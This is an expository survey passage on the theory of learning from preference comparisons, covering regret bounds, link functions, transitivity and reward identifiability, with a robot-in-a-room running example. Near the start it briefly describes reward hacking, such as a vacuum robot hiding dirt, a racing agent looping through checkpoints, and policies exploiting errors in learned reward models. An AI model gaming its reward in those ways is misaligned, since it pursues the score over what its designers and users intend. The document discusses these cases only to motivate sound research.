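# Reinforcement learning from preference comparisons: what can and cannot be guaranteed

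## The learning problem and what counts as a guarantee

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, without giving it a numerical score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tries things out, receives numbers that rate its behaviour, and adjusts to increase their total. In the preference-based version, a person says which of two stretches of behaviour is better, and the agent must learn to act well from a series of such answers. Researchers have applied the idea to simulated robots, Atari games and driving, and a closely related method is used to train language models. Theorists study how many answers the agent needs, how people must choose for those answers to suffice, and how close the agent can provably get to the best possible behaviour.

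### A robot crossing a room

A robot has to travel from the door of a room to a charging dock on the opposite side. The floor is a five-by-five grid of squares, and a rug covers the nine in the middle, where the wheels sometimes slip. The square on which the robot stands is the *state*. At every time step the robot picks an *action*, a move of one square north, south, east or west. On the rug, a move east might leave the robot where it was one time in five. These transition probabilities depend only on the current square and the chosen move, not on how the robot got there. This is the "Markov" property of a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of such problems. The model consists of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and a reward function $r(s,a)$, which assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the *episodic* form, every run starts afresh, here at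 the door, and ends after a fixed number of steps $H$, the horizon, which is 20 in this example.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state and often for each time step. Running a policy for one episode produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of 20 squares and 20 moves. A *segment* is part of a trajectory, such as steps 5 to 10. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. Because the wheels slip, the same policy can produce a good trajectory in one episode and a poor one in the next, so we judge a policy $\pi$ by its expected return, called its *value* and written $V^\pi$. An optimal policy has the highest value, $V^*$.

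The designer of an ordinary system would now write down the reward function, perhaps 10 for reaching the dock, minus 1 for every step and minus 5 for a collision. In the preference-based setting, the states, actions and transitions are the same, but nobody writes down a reward function. The person may have a *utility* for each trajectory, a number that rates it, but the learner can't observe it. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that this utility exists and is the sum of hidden rewards for the individual steps, which makes it equal to the return. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) instead lets the utility depend on the trajectory as a whole.

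### Two trajectories, one bit

In each round of learning in Novoseller and colleagues' setup, the agent selects two policies and runs each for one episode. A person then picks the better of the two resulting trajectories, with no ties allowed and some chance of error. The agent updates its estimates and selects the next pair. Suppose one policy drives the robot straight over the rug, and it slips twice and docks after six steps, while the other takes it around the edge and it docks after eight. The person prefers the detour, and this choice gives the robot one bit of feedback for 40 time steps of activity.

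Papers differ in which trajectories they compare. In the 2026 regret paper just mentioned, a fixed reference policy supplies one of the two trajectories. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used pairs of short segments that start from the same state, because they thought an expert could assess these more easily. Their segments were 10 steps long, or 300 in a bicycle simulator, where 300 steps took a few seconds of riding. Later deep-learning systems also show people segments, which saves them effort, according to Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. But Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask for judgements on whole trajectories, because the usual models of how people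 judge segments may be wrong.

Designers use preference comparisons instead of numerical rewards mostly because the numbers are hard to get right. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe cars that block a motorway on-ramp because their reward is the mean speed of traffic, and a racing agent that circles through the same checkpoints for points and never finishes. The usual remedy is to watch the agent misbehave, edit the reward and train again. Some outcomes are hard to put a number on at all. A cancer-treatment policy should avoid the patient's death above all else, but an infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so somebody has to choose a finite one, such as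 the −60 used in a study cited by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012).

To answer a comparison, a person has to recognise the better behaviour but need not assign it a numerical reward or be able to demonstrate it. Comparisons do not fully prevent a policy from gaming its reward, though. Many methods fit a reward model to the answers and then optimise that model, and the policy can exploit the model's errors much as it would exploit errors in a carelessly designed reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe this danger for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Comparisons are also expensive to collect. To avoid needing large sets of them, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a flawed hand-written reward and use people's answers only to repair it.

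Comparisons are convenient, but they give the learner less information than numerical rewards would. Adding 100 to the utility of every trajectory would leave the person's answers unchanged, because in the standard models they depend only on differences in utility. A single answer also doesn't show whether the detour was slightly better or far better. The learner can estimate that only from how often people reverse their verdict, and only if it assumes some link function between utility differences and choice probabilities. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that the lack of numerical rewards rules out many standard methods. Methods such as Q-learning keep a running numerical estimate of the return to expect from each state and action, and they need observed rewards to update it.

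The robot also isn't told the reason for the judgement. If it received an absolute reward at every step, it would be penalised at the moment it slipped. But it gets only one bit for two whole trajectories, so it cannot tell whether the person disliked the slipping, the tyre marks on the rug or the final approach to the dock. Working out which part mattered is the problem of *credit assignment*. Novoseller and colleagues describe a trajectory by counting how often each pair of state and action occurs. The robot's room has 25 × 4 = 100 such pairs, so there are 100 hidden rewards to estimate, and each answer bears only on the difference between two lists of counts.

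### Duels without states

The comparison problem has a simpler form that theorists understood much earlier. In a *bandit* problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among $K$ options, or arms, and no choice affects what is available next. In 2009, *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, replaced the payoff of the chosen arm with a noisy comparison between two arms. Its main example was a search engine newly installed on a company's internal network, with several built-in ranking methods. Users cannot put a number on the quality of a result list, but if the engine interleaves the results of two methods, their clicks show which one they favour. A *dueling bandit* is thus preference-based reinforcement learning with a single state.

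Let $\tfrac12 + \Delta_{ij}$ be the probability that arm $i$ beats arm $j$. The natural candidate for the best arm is the *Condorcet winner*, the arm that beats every other arm with probability above one half. It can differ from the *Borda winner*, the arm with the highest average probability of winning, as *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) stresses. Suppose arm 1 beats arms 2 and 3 with probability 0.51 each, and arm 2 beats arm 3 with probability 0.9. Arm 1 is the Condorcet winner, but arm 2 is the Borda winner because it wins about 70 per cent of its duels on average, while arm 1 wins 51 per cent.

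A Condorcet winner need not exist. For example, arm 1 may usually beat arm 2, arm 2 usually beat arm 3, and arm 3 usually beat arm 1. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) lists the frequent absence of a Condorcet winner as the concept's most important shortcoming. If every arm has a fixed utility and the arm with higher utility wins each comparison more than half the time, cycles are impossible and the arm with the highest utility is the Condorcet winner.

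Much of language-model training stays close to this simple case. Liu and colleagues describe the common simplification, which treats the prompt as the state, the entire response as one action, and prompts as independent of each other. Each episode then lasts one step, which avoids the difficulties of long episodes.

Wirth and colleagues describe work from 2013 and 2014 that treated each policy as an arm and let policies duel, but this approach needs new comparisons for every pair of policies. Even if the robot always makes the same move on the same square, it has $4^{25}$ policies, about a million billion. It also cannot choose its trajectories freely. For example, it has to reach the far corner before it can find out which move is better there.

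Random returns cause a subtler problem. The policy that wins most comparisons can have the lower expected return, even when the person has a utility function and reports it faithfully. Xu and colleagues give an example with two policies. One earns a return of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while the other always earns 0.01. The risky policy has ten times the expected return, but a judge who never errs will prefer its trajectory in only one comparison out of ten.

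Xu and colleagues also prove that error-free comparisons of trajectories can produce cycles among policies. For example, suppose policy A earns 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, policy B earns 1, 6 or 8, and policy C earns 3, 5 or 7. All three have an expected return of 5, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible pairings. To rule such cases out, Xu and colleagues directly assume that a policy wins more than half of its comparisons with a lower-value policy, by a margin that grows with the difference in value. This is a substantial assumption about the environment as much as the person judging, because the cycle in the example comes from randomness in the returns, even though the judge makes no errors.

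### Regret bounds and ε-optimal policies

A guarantee in this field is a theorem that an algorithm performs at least as well as a stated bound if people choose according to the assumed model. Such a theorem usually takes one of two forms.

A *regret bound* limits what the agent loses while it learns. Novoseller and colleagues define the regret over $N$ rounds as the expected value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(2V^{*}-V^{\pi_{i1}}-V^{\pi_{i2}}\right),$$

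where $\pi_{i1}$ and $\pi_{i2}$ are the two policies of round $i$. Both count, because the robot carries out both. What matters is how the total grows. If it stays below $4\sqrt{N}$, for example, the average loss per round is at most 0.4 after 100 rounds and at most 0.04 after 10,000, so the agent's behaviour approaches the optimum. A bound that grows in proportion to $N$ is worthless, since an agent that never learns anything satisfies it. It also matters whether the bound holds at every $N$ or only in the limit, because a limit puts no figure on the loss after any actual number of rounds.

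In dueling bandits, the arms may have no numerical values to subtract, so regret is measured in win probabilities. The usual definition averages the margins by which the best arm would beat the two chosen arms. Converting a bound on this regret into a bound on lost utility therefore requires a link function between win probabilities and utilities. Yue and colleagues called a version that counts both arms strong regret, and one that counts only the better of the two weak regret. Comparisons also make exploration and exploitation harder to balance, because strong regret is zero only when the best arm is compared with itself, and that comparison gives the learner no information.

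The other form of guarantee covers only the policy the algorithm returns at the end, not how the agent behaves while learning. A policy $\hat\pi$ is *ε-optimal* if $V^{*}-V^{\hat\pi}\le\varepsilon$, and the algorithm is guaranteed to return such a policy with probability at least $1-\delta$. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the returned policy has a value within 0.05 of the optimum with probability at least 0.99, but otherwise it may be arbitrarily bad.

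Which form is more useful depends on where the learning takes place. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) explains that regret weights each comparison by how bad the compared options are, while a count of comparisons weights them all equally. Low regret matters for a robot that learns in somebody's living room, but less for one that learns in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. In bandits, a bound on the number of comparisons also gives a bound on regret. A learner can first identify the best arm, with a failure probability of $1/T$ over $T$ rounds, and then play only that arm. Since each round adds at most 1 to the regret, the expected regret is at most the number of comparisons used for exploration plus a constant.

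Xu and colleagues use two measures of how much data an algorithm needs to find an ε-optimal policy. *Comparison complexity* is the number of human answers needed for a given ε and δ, and *step complexity* is the number of interactions with the environment. They separate the two because a person's answer is often harder to obtain than a robot's move. The robot may explore for thousands of steps before it asks a person to compare anything. Novoseller and colleagues consider applications where a trial is as hard to obtain as an answer, such as adaptive experiments or robots working with people whose reactions nobody can simulate. An algorithm that asks few questions but takes many steps would be of little use there.

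### From working systems to theorems

The first methods came with few guarantees. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) had a robot demonstrate a policy, let an expert rank it against earlier ones, and learned an estimate of the return from the rankings. It then used the estimate to search for the next policy to demonstrate. In a simulated maze, with a fixed rule in place of the expert, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the rankings directly. The paper proved convergence only for RiverSwim, an artificial problem in which the agent must keep moving right along a chain of states.

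In 2012, Wilson and colleagues used a probability distribution over policies and a procedure for choosing informative questions, and tested this approach on four control problems with a simulated expert. The same year, Fürnkranz and colleagues proposed a formal framework that only partially ordered trajectories instead of assigning them numbers. Two trajectories could therefore be incomparable, for instance when each served a different goal better. However, their first implementation still derived its preferences from observed utilities.

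A 2017 review by Wirth and colleagues found that the area "still lacks a coherent framework" and that most publications left their assumptions unstated. Two years later, Novoseller and colleagues still called it an open challenge to design formal frameworks that allow tractable analysis. They gave an asymptotic regret guarantee for their algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling, which they believed was the first in the area. In 2020, Xu and colleagues described the theory as "still in its infancy" and gave the first analysis for a finite number of steps and comparisons. The literature has since grown unevenly. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a fair amount of research on preference-based bandits but only a few works on preference feedback in reinforcement learning proper.

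## From utility to choice: the assumptions the analyses make

Every guarantee in this field depends on a model of the person who answers. The usual model gives each trajectory a hidden utility and uses a link function to turn the difference between two utilities into the probability that the person chooses one trajectory over the other. Most proofs add conditions on the link function, the answers and the set of utilities that the algorithm considers. Each condition makes some step of the proof work, but it is also an assumption about people, and not always a plausible one.

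### A utility for every trajectory

For Novoseller and colleagues, the utility of a trajectory is its return:

$$u(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)=\mathbf r^{\top}\mathbf x(\tau),$$

where $\mathbf x(\tau)$ lists the visit counts of the pairs of state and action, and $\mathbf r$ their hidden rewards. This *additive* form keeps the problem small. Once the learner has estimated the robot's 100 rewards and the transition probabilities, ordinary planning methods can compute the best policy. In return, the person has to judge an episode by adding up its moments. Five identical collisions are exactly five times as bad as one, and a collision at the end counts no more than one at the start.

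Simple wishes can break this rule. Suppose the owner minds if the robot drives on the rug at all, but doesn't care how often. Only the first crossing then makes the outcome worse for the owner, and no fixed rewards for squares and moves can add up to that.

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, use a more general form, in which the utility belongs to the trajectory as a whole:

$$u(\tau)=\langle \phi(\tau),\mathbf w^*\rangle .$$

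Here $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of $d$ numerical features of the trajectory, and $\mathbf w^*$ contains their weights. The learner knows the features but not the weights. If the features are visit counts, this is the additive form again. But a feature can also record whether the robot ever touched the rug, which captures the owner's wish.

Planning is harder when the person values the trajectory as a whole. A robot that has already crossed the rug loses nothing by crossing it again, so its best move depends on its past as well as its current square. The optimal policy may therefore depend on the whole history, and the number of such policies is super-exponential. Pacchiano and colleagues have to prove that the policies that could be optimal for some choice of weights form a much smaller set. A designer could avoid the difficulty by adding "has touched the rug" to the state, but would have to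 know beforehand that it matters. The designer also has to choose the features beforehand, and the analysis assumes that the person values the trajectory only in terms of those features.

When people compare segments, analyses usually replace $u(\tau)$ with the partial return. The regret preference model instead assumes that people judge how far a segment departs from optimal decisions.

### Choices that depend only on the difference

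The second assumption connects utility to choice:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\bigl(u(\tau_1)-u(\tau_2)\bigr).$$

The link function $\sigma$ never decreases and satisfies $\sigma(-x)=1-\sigma(x)$, where $x$ is the utility difference. It therefore equals one half at zero, and it makes no difference which trajectory the person sees first. Four links are common.

| Link | Probability of choosing the first trajectory |
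|---|---|
| Noiseless | 1 if $x>0$, ½ if $x=0$, 0 if $x<0$ |
| Linear | $\tfrac12+kx$, for $x$ between $-\tfrac{1}{2k}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2k}$ |
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry model) | $1/(1+e^{-x/c})$ |
| Normal (Thurstone model) | $\Phi(x)$, the cumulative normal distribution |

In the logistic link, $c$ is a "temperature". The person picks the worse trajectory more often when $c$ is higher. In the examples below, $c = 1$ unless stated otherwise.

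The logistic and normal links can describe a person who perceives each utility with a random error and picks whichever trajectory seems better. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone model. Errors from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, give the Bradley–Terry model, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Both models assume that the errors have the same spread for every pair, so a person who follows either model is as reliable on two complicated 20-step trajectories as on two simple ones with the same utility difference.

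The choice of link depends a good deal on mathematical convenience. With the linear link, the expected answer is a linear function of the hidden rewards, so Novoseller and colleagues can estimate them by linear regression. However, the formula must give a probability between 0 and 1. If utilities can differ by up to 10, $k$ can be at most 0.05, and a difference of 1 then moves the probability only from 0.50 to 0.55. The logistic link works for differences of any size, and its weights can be estimated by ordinary logistic regression.

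The Bradley–Terry model also implies that preference odds multiply along a chain, because the odds of preferring one trajectory to another are $e^{x}$. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model predicts that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1. This lets the learner draw conclusions about pairs that nobody has compared. Fang and colleagues note that $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, but the model needs only $n-1$ free numbers, which for ten trajectories means 9 instead of 45. Real answers may not follow the multiplication rule, and the usual fitting procedure returns scores even when they don't. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) therefore examines which patterns of preference a Bradley–Terry model can represent.

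The next table gives the logistic probabilities for several utility differences, together with the slope of the curve at each point.

| Utility difference | Probability of choosing the better trajectory | Wrong answers | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 1 in 2.6 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1 in 3.7 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 1 in 149 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.000045 |

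### A known link with a minimum slope

Most analyses assume that the learner knows the link function exactly, because it needs the link to convert preference frequencies into utilities. Suppose people prefer one new route to the robot's present route in 75 per cent of their answers, and a second new route in 95 per cent. The second route's improvement over the present one is then 2.7 times as large as the first's under the logistic link (2.94 against 1.10), 2.4 times under the normal link, and 1.8 times under the linear link. These ratios determine whether a gamble on the larger improvement is worth taking. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that uncertainty between just two candidate links can leave the optimal policy undetermined.

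Wang and colleagues also require a slope bound,

$$\sigma'(x)\ge\alpha>0\quad\text{for all } x\in[-H,H].$$

With it, an error of $\eta$ in an estimated probability becomes an error of at most $\eta/\alpha$ in the estimated utility difference. The table shows why this matters. When the true difference is near zero, an error of 0.003 in the logistic probability shifts the estimated difference by about 0.012. When the true difference is 5, the same error can put the estimate as low as 4.6 or as high as 5.6. The normal curve flattens even faster, with a slope of about 0.0000015 at 5.

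Since $\alpha$ has to hold over the whole range, the largest possible difference between two returns determines it. If the robot can earn a reward between 0 and 1 at each of its 20 steps, that difference is 20, and the logistic slope there is about two billionths. The slope is positive, so the theorems apply, but their bounds get worse as $\alpha$ shrinks.

Other papers state the same condition through $\kappa$, the largest value of $1/\sigma'$. Pacchiano and colleagues keep $\kappa$ finite by assuming known bounds on the weights, $\|\mathbf w^*\|\le W$, and the features, $\|\phi(\tau)\|\le B$. In 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the same assumptions of linear utility, a logistic link, and known $W$ and $B$, and also used $\kappa$.

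The slope bound is an odd assumption to make about people because it excludes a judge who never errs. The noiseless link, which describes such a judge, is flat everywhere except for its jump at zero, so it violates the bound. For the bound to hold, people must occasionally pick the worse trajectory, even when the difference is large.

Some recent work does not assume that the link is known. Zhang and Ying (2025) argue in *Sign-SZPO* that preferences vary too much over time and between people to fit one known logistic curve. They assume only that the link is strictly increasing, symmetric and smooth, with a positive slope at zero. Their algorithm estimates which of two policies is better, but not by how much. It provably approaches a policy that small changes no longer improve, which may not be optimal. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, studies single-step problems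 such as language-model training, where assuming the wrong link can bias the inferred rewards. For each candidate policy, one of his methods finds the increasing curve that, used as the link, best explains the answers. It then keeps the policy whose curve fits best.

### Independent answers and a utility within reach

The analyses also assume that an answer depends only on the two trajectories shown. For dueling bandits, Busa-Fekete and colleagues state explicitly that the probabilities in a comparison do not depend on the outcomes of earlier rounds. The learner can therefore estimate these probabilities by averaging repeated answers to the same question. After 100 independent answers to a question where both answers are equally likely, the observed frequency is typically within about 0.05 of the true probability.

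The algorithm of Wang and colleagues asks for the same comparison many times and averages the results, so it relies on the answers being independent. A real person would probably remember the first answer and repeat it, in which case 100 answers carry no more information than one. Asking 100 different people avoids the problem, but only if they all share one utility function.

A learning algorithm chooses each question in light of earlier answers, so the data are not independent. Novoseller and colleagues assume only that the error in the next answer averages zero, given everything that has happened so far. This lets the algorithm adapt freely, but it still rules out a person who tires or changes standards. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, lists this as a gap between theory and practice, since people's preferences shift as they label many examples in a row. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement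 Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* relaxes the requirement a little by letting several sources of answers depart from the assumed model, as long as their deviations stay within a total budget, but it still assumes a known link.

Finally, the true utility must belong to the set of utilities the algorithm searches, a condition known as *realizability*. Wang and colleagues write it as $r^*\in\mathcal R$. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate reward functions and removes those that fit the person's answers badly. If the remaining candidates roughly agree about a trajectory, the algorithm doesn't query the person. This is safe only because the true function is in the set from the start and, with high probability, is never removed. If the robot's owner cares about noise but no feature records it, the remaining candidates may agree and all be wrong.

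### Stochastic transitivity

Some analyses restrict the choice probabilities directly instead of using a link function. Yue and colleagues used two such conditions for dueling bandits. Both concern margins, where one option's margin over another is its probability of winning minus one half. If A is better than B and B is better than C, *strong stochastic transitivity* requires A's margin over C to be at least the larger of A's margin over B and B's margin over C. The *stochastic triangle inequality* requires A's margin over C to be at most the sum of those two margins. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) also defines moderate and weak forms of transitivity. The moderate form replaces the larger of the two margins with the smaller, and the weak form replaces it with zero.

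Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7, and B beats C with probability 0.6. The conditions and models then have the following consequences.

| Condition or model | Probability that A beats C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 0.6 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.7 |
| Stochastic triangle inequality | at most 0.8 |
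| Bradley–Terry model | 0.778 |
| Thurstone model | 0.782 |
| Linear link | 0.8 |

Under strong stochastic transitivity, the second-best arm is the hardest to tell apart from the best, so a learner with enough answers to separate those two has enough to separate the best arm from any other. Yue and colleagues describe the triangle inequality as diminishing returns, since improving an arm that is already far ahead raises its probability of winning only slightly. The inequality also limits regret, because when the learner compares two arms, the weaker one's shortfall against the best arm is at most the stronger one's shortfall plus the margin between the two.

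Every model with one utility per item and an increasing link function satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but not every model that satisfies it has this form. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars, numbered 1 to 4, that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre and get less comfortable in that order. A buyer always picks the more economical car if the gap is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise tends to pick the more comfortable one. The buyer chooses car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 over car 4 every time.

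No utilities fit these numbers, whatever link function is used. Since 6/8 exceeds 5/8, car 1's utility must exceed car 2's by more than car 3's exceeds car 4's, so $u_1-u_2>u_3-u_4$. Rearranging gives $u_1-u_3>u_2-u_4$, so the buyer should choose 1 over 3 at least as often as 2 over 4, but the buyer does so less often. Even so, the order of the cars never reverses, and strong stochastic transitivity holds.

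Shah and colleagues also prove that without the link, under strong stochastic transitivity alone, the best possible estimate of all pairwise probabilities improves with more data at nearly the same rate as under a Bradley–Terry model. However, the method that achieves this rate takes too long to compute. Under the moderate or weak form of transitivity, the worst-case error is almost as bad as with no assumption. Strong transitivity can also fail, as it did in every search-engine problem used in the experiments of *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*.

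### From trajectories to policies

All these conditions concern the items that people compare, which in reinforcement learning are trajectories, whereas the assumption of Xu and colleagues concerns policies. Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be random trajectories that policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ produce from the same state $s$. Whenever $\pi_1$ has the higher value there,

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)-\tfrac12\;\ge\;C_0\bigl(V^{\pi_1}(s)-V^{\pi_2}(s)\bigr)$$

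for some constant $C_0>0$. With $C_0=0.5$, a policy whose value is higher by 0.1 must win at least 55 per cent of its comparisons. The assumption names no link function and says nothing about any particular pair of trajectories. It makes the policy with the highest value a Condorcet winner. It also lets the proof convert win rates into values: a policy that loses to the best one by a margin of only 0.01 has a value at most $0.01/C_0$ lower. Some of the dueling-bandit methods that Xu and colleagues use as components need strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality as well, in both cases for policies.

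The linear link guarantees the policy-level condition. If every pair of trajectories satisfies $P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)-\tfrac12=k\,(u(\tau_1)-u(\tau_2))$, averaging over random trajectories gives

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)-\tfrac12=k\,\bigl(V^{\pi_1}(s)-V^{\pi_2}(s)\bigr),$$

because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. The margins between policies are then exactly proportional to the differences in value, and the cycles that random returns can cause under error-free judging disappear.

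Xu and colleagues prove one other case, in which transitions are deterministic and the better trajectory always wins by the same margin. Each policy they consider then produces a single trajectory, so comparing trajectories amounts to comparing policies. For the same reason, a logistic link also suffices in a deterministic environment with bounded returns.

When transitions are random, a logistic link between trajectories does not guarantee that the policy with the higher value wins most comparisons. In the earlier example, a risky policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while a safe one always earns 0.01. The risky policy has the higher value, and at temperature 1 it wins 52 per cent of the comparisons. At temperature 0.001, where judging is close to error-free, it wins only 10 per cent.

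More noise does not cure the problem. If the safe policy always earns 0.099, its value is still below the risky policy's 0.1. Yet at temperature 1 the risky policy wins with probability

$$0.1\,\sigma(0.901)+0.9\,\sigma(-0.099)\approx 0.4989,$$

so the worse policy wins slightly more often. The logistic curve bends, and the rare large win therefore counts for less in the probabilities than it does in the expected return.

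Xu and colleagues note that their condition holds under the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, but they mean versions that apply the link to the values of the policies. Pacchiano and colleagues also apply the logistic link to policies, defining $P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)=\sigma(u(\pi_1)-u(\pi_2))$, where $u(\pi)$ is the policy's expected utility. In the last example, this formula gives the risky policy a 0.5002 probability of being preferred, just above one half, but someone comparing single trajectories under the logistic model would prefer it with probability 0.4989.

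Zhang and Ying derive a similar condition instead of assuming it, by changing what people compare. Their learner shows a person a batch of $D$ trajectories from each of two policies, and the person judges which batch has the higher average return. As the batches grow, their average returns approach the policies' values. The smallest difference in value that such comparisons can reliably detect is at most of the order of $H/\sqrt D$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving this limit takes four times as many trajectories per batch. Zhang and Ying concede that people may not be able to average the returns of a large batch accurately.

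## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about the utility

Suppose that people choose exactly as one of these models predicts, and that they answer every question as often as the learner likes. The learner then knows the exact probability that people prefer any trajectory or segment to any other. Some utilities may still produce the same probabilities, so the learner cannot tell them apart. This does harm only if those utilities call for different behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls a preference model *identifiable* if every reward function that best fits such unlimited answers has the same optimal policies as the true one. The definition covers every environment and every segment length, so one counterexample shows that a model is not identifiable. Knox and colleagues found several for the usual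 model, in which people prefer the segment with the higher partial return.

### Error-free answers

In one counterexample, the agent makes a single choice between a safe action with utility 0 and a risky action with an equal chance of utility +11 or −10. The risky action is better because its expected utility is 0.5. If the win had utility 9 instead of 11, the risky action's expected utility would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. A person who never errs would give the same answers in both cases, preferring the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss. The learner can infer only the order of the three outcomes from these answers, but the right choice depends on how large the possible gain is compared with the possible loss.

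The same failure can occur without any randomness. Suppose a robot can leave a room by one rough step with a penalty of 10, or by a detour of two smooth steps. If each smooth step has a penalty of 4, the detour is better, with a total penalty of 8. If each has a penalty of 6, the detour's total is 12 and the rough step is better. A person who compares single steps prefers a smooth step to the rough one in both cases. Comparing whole trajectories would show which route is better here. But for any fixed segment length, Knox and colleagues can construct a similar environment in which the detour is one step longer than the segments.

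Longer episodes can make error-free answers more informative. If the agent chooses between safe and risky twice per episode, a person can compare an episode containing one win and one loss with an episode containing two safe outcomes. The episode with the win and loss returns +1 if a win pays 11 and −1 if it pays 9, so the answer shows which action is better. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally that if episodes are endless and any sequence of states and actions counts as a trajectory, two reward functions rank all trajectories alike only if one return is a shifted and positively rescaled copy of the other. Real environments allow only some sequences, and the single-choice example allows just three.

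### Why errors help

Errors reveal the relative sizes of utility differences if people make fewer of them when the difference is larger. If the safe outcome is 10 units better than the loss, the logistic link with a temperature of 10 implies that people prefer it to the loss in 73.1 per cent of their answers. They prefer the win to the safe outcome in 75.0 per cent if the win is 11 units better, but in only 71.1 per cent if it is 9 units better. The learner can therefore tell which difference is larger by comparing how often people express each preference. It doesn't need to know the temperature, because the ratio of the two log odds is 11 to 10 or 9 to 10 at any temperature above zero.

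Collecting this information can take a very large number of comparisons. At a temperature of 1, people mistakenly prefer the safe outcome to a win of 11 about once in 60,000 answers, and to a win of 9 about once in 8,100.

The errors must also have the right form. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) stress that their positive results rely heavily on the precise structure of the noise. If a person picks the worse outcome in 10 per cent of comparisons, however large the difference between the outcomes, the learner again finds out only the order of the outcomes. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret preference model doesn't need errors at all.

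The learner also assumes, less visibly, that it can use utilities inferred from how often a person errs to evaluate gambles. This can fail because the person's errors and attitude to risk may imply different utilities. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 or 0 with equal chance, even though the second earns 5.5 on average. Suppose a person has this preference, but their errors imply utilities of 0, 5 and 11 for the three outcomes. A learner that maximises expected utility will then take the gamble against the person's wishes. Comparisons of single trajectories cannot reveal the conflict, because none of them involves a gamble.

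A learner could instead ask people to compare gambles. Skalse and colleagues show that if people always prefer the gamble with the higher expected return, their answers determine the return up to a shift and a positive rescaling, even though those answers contain no errors.

### A flat or unknown link

Wang and colleagues assume that the link is known and has a positive minimum slope, and they justify both conditions with short impossibility proofs. In each proof, an agent chooses once between action a, which leads to outcome 1 or outcome 3, and action b, which always leads to outcome 2.

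In the proof for a flat link, people always prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3. Utilities of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these answers, and so do utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5. If action a leads to outcomes 1 and 3 with equal chance, it is worth −0.25 in the first case and +0.25 in the second, while b is worth 0 in both. This is the safe-or-risky problem again. The proof works only if the link is completely flat away from zero. If the link has a very small slope instead, the learner can still identify the utilities in the limit, but needs many more comparisons. A partly flat link can also be enough. If people never err once the difference exceeds 1, the learner can still measure a difference of 3 by adding up smaller differences, as long as there are suitable trajectories in between.

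The proof for an unknown link uses two candidate links. One is logistic, and the other rises with slope 1 up to a utility difference of 0.3 and with slope 0.516 beyond it. Both fit the same three probabilities, but they imply different utilities.

| Comparison | Probability | Utility difference, logistic link | Utility difference, bent link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 over outcome 2 | 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.2 |
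| Outcome 2 over outcome 3 | 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.3 |
| Outcome 1 over outcome 3 | 0.903 | 2.233 | 0.5 |

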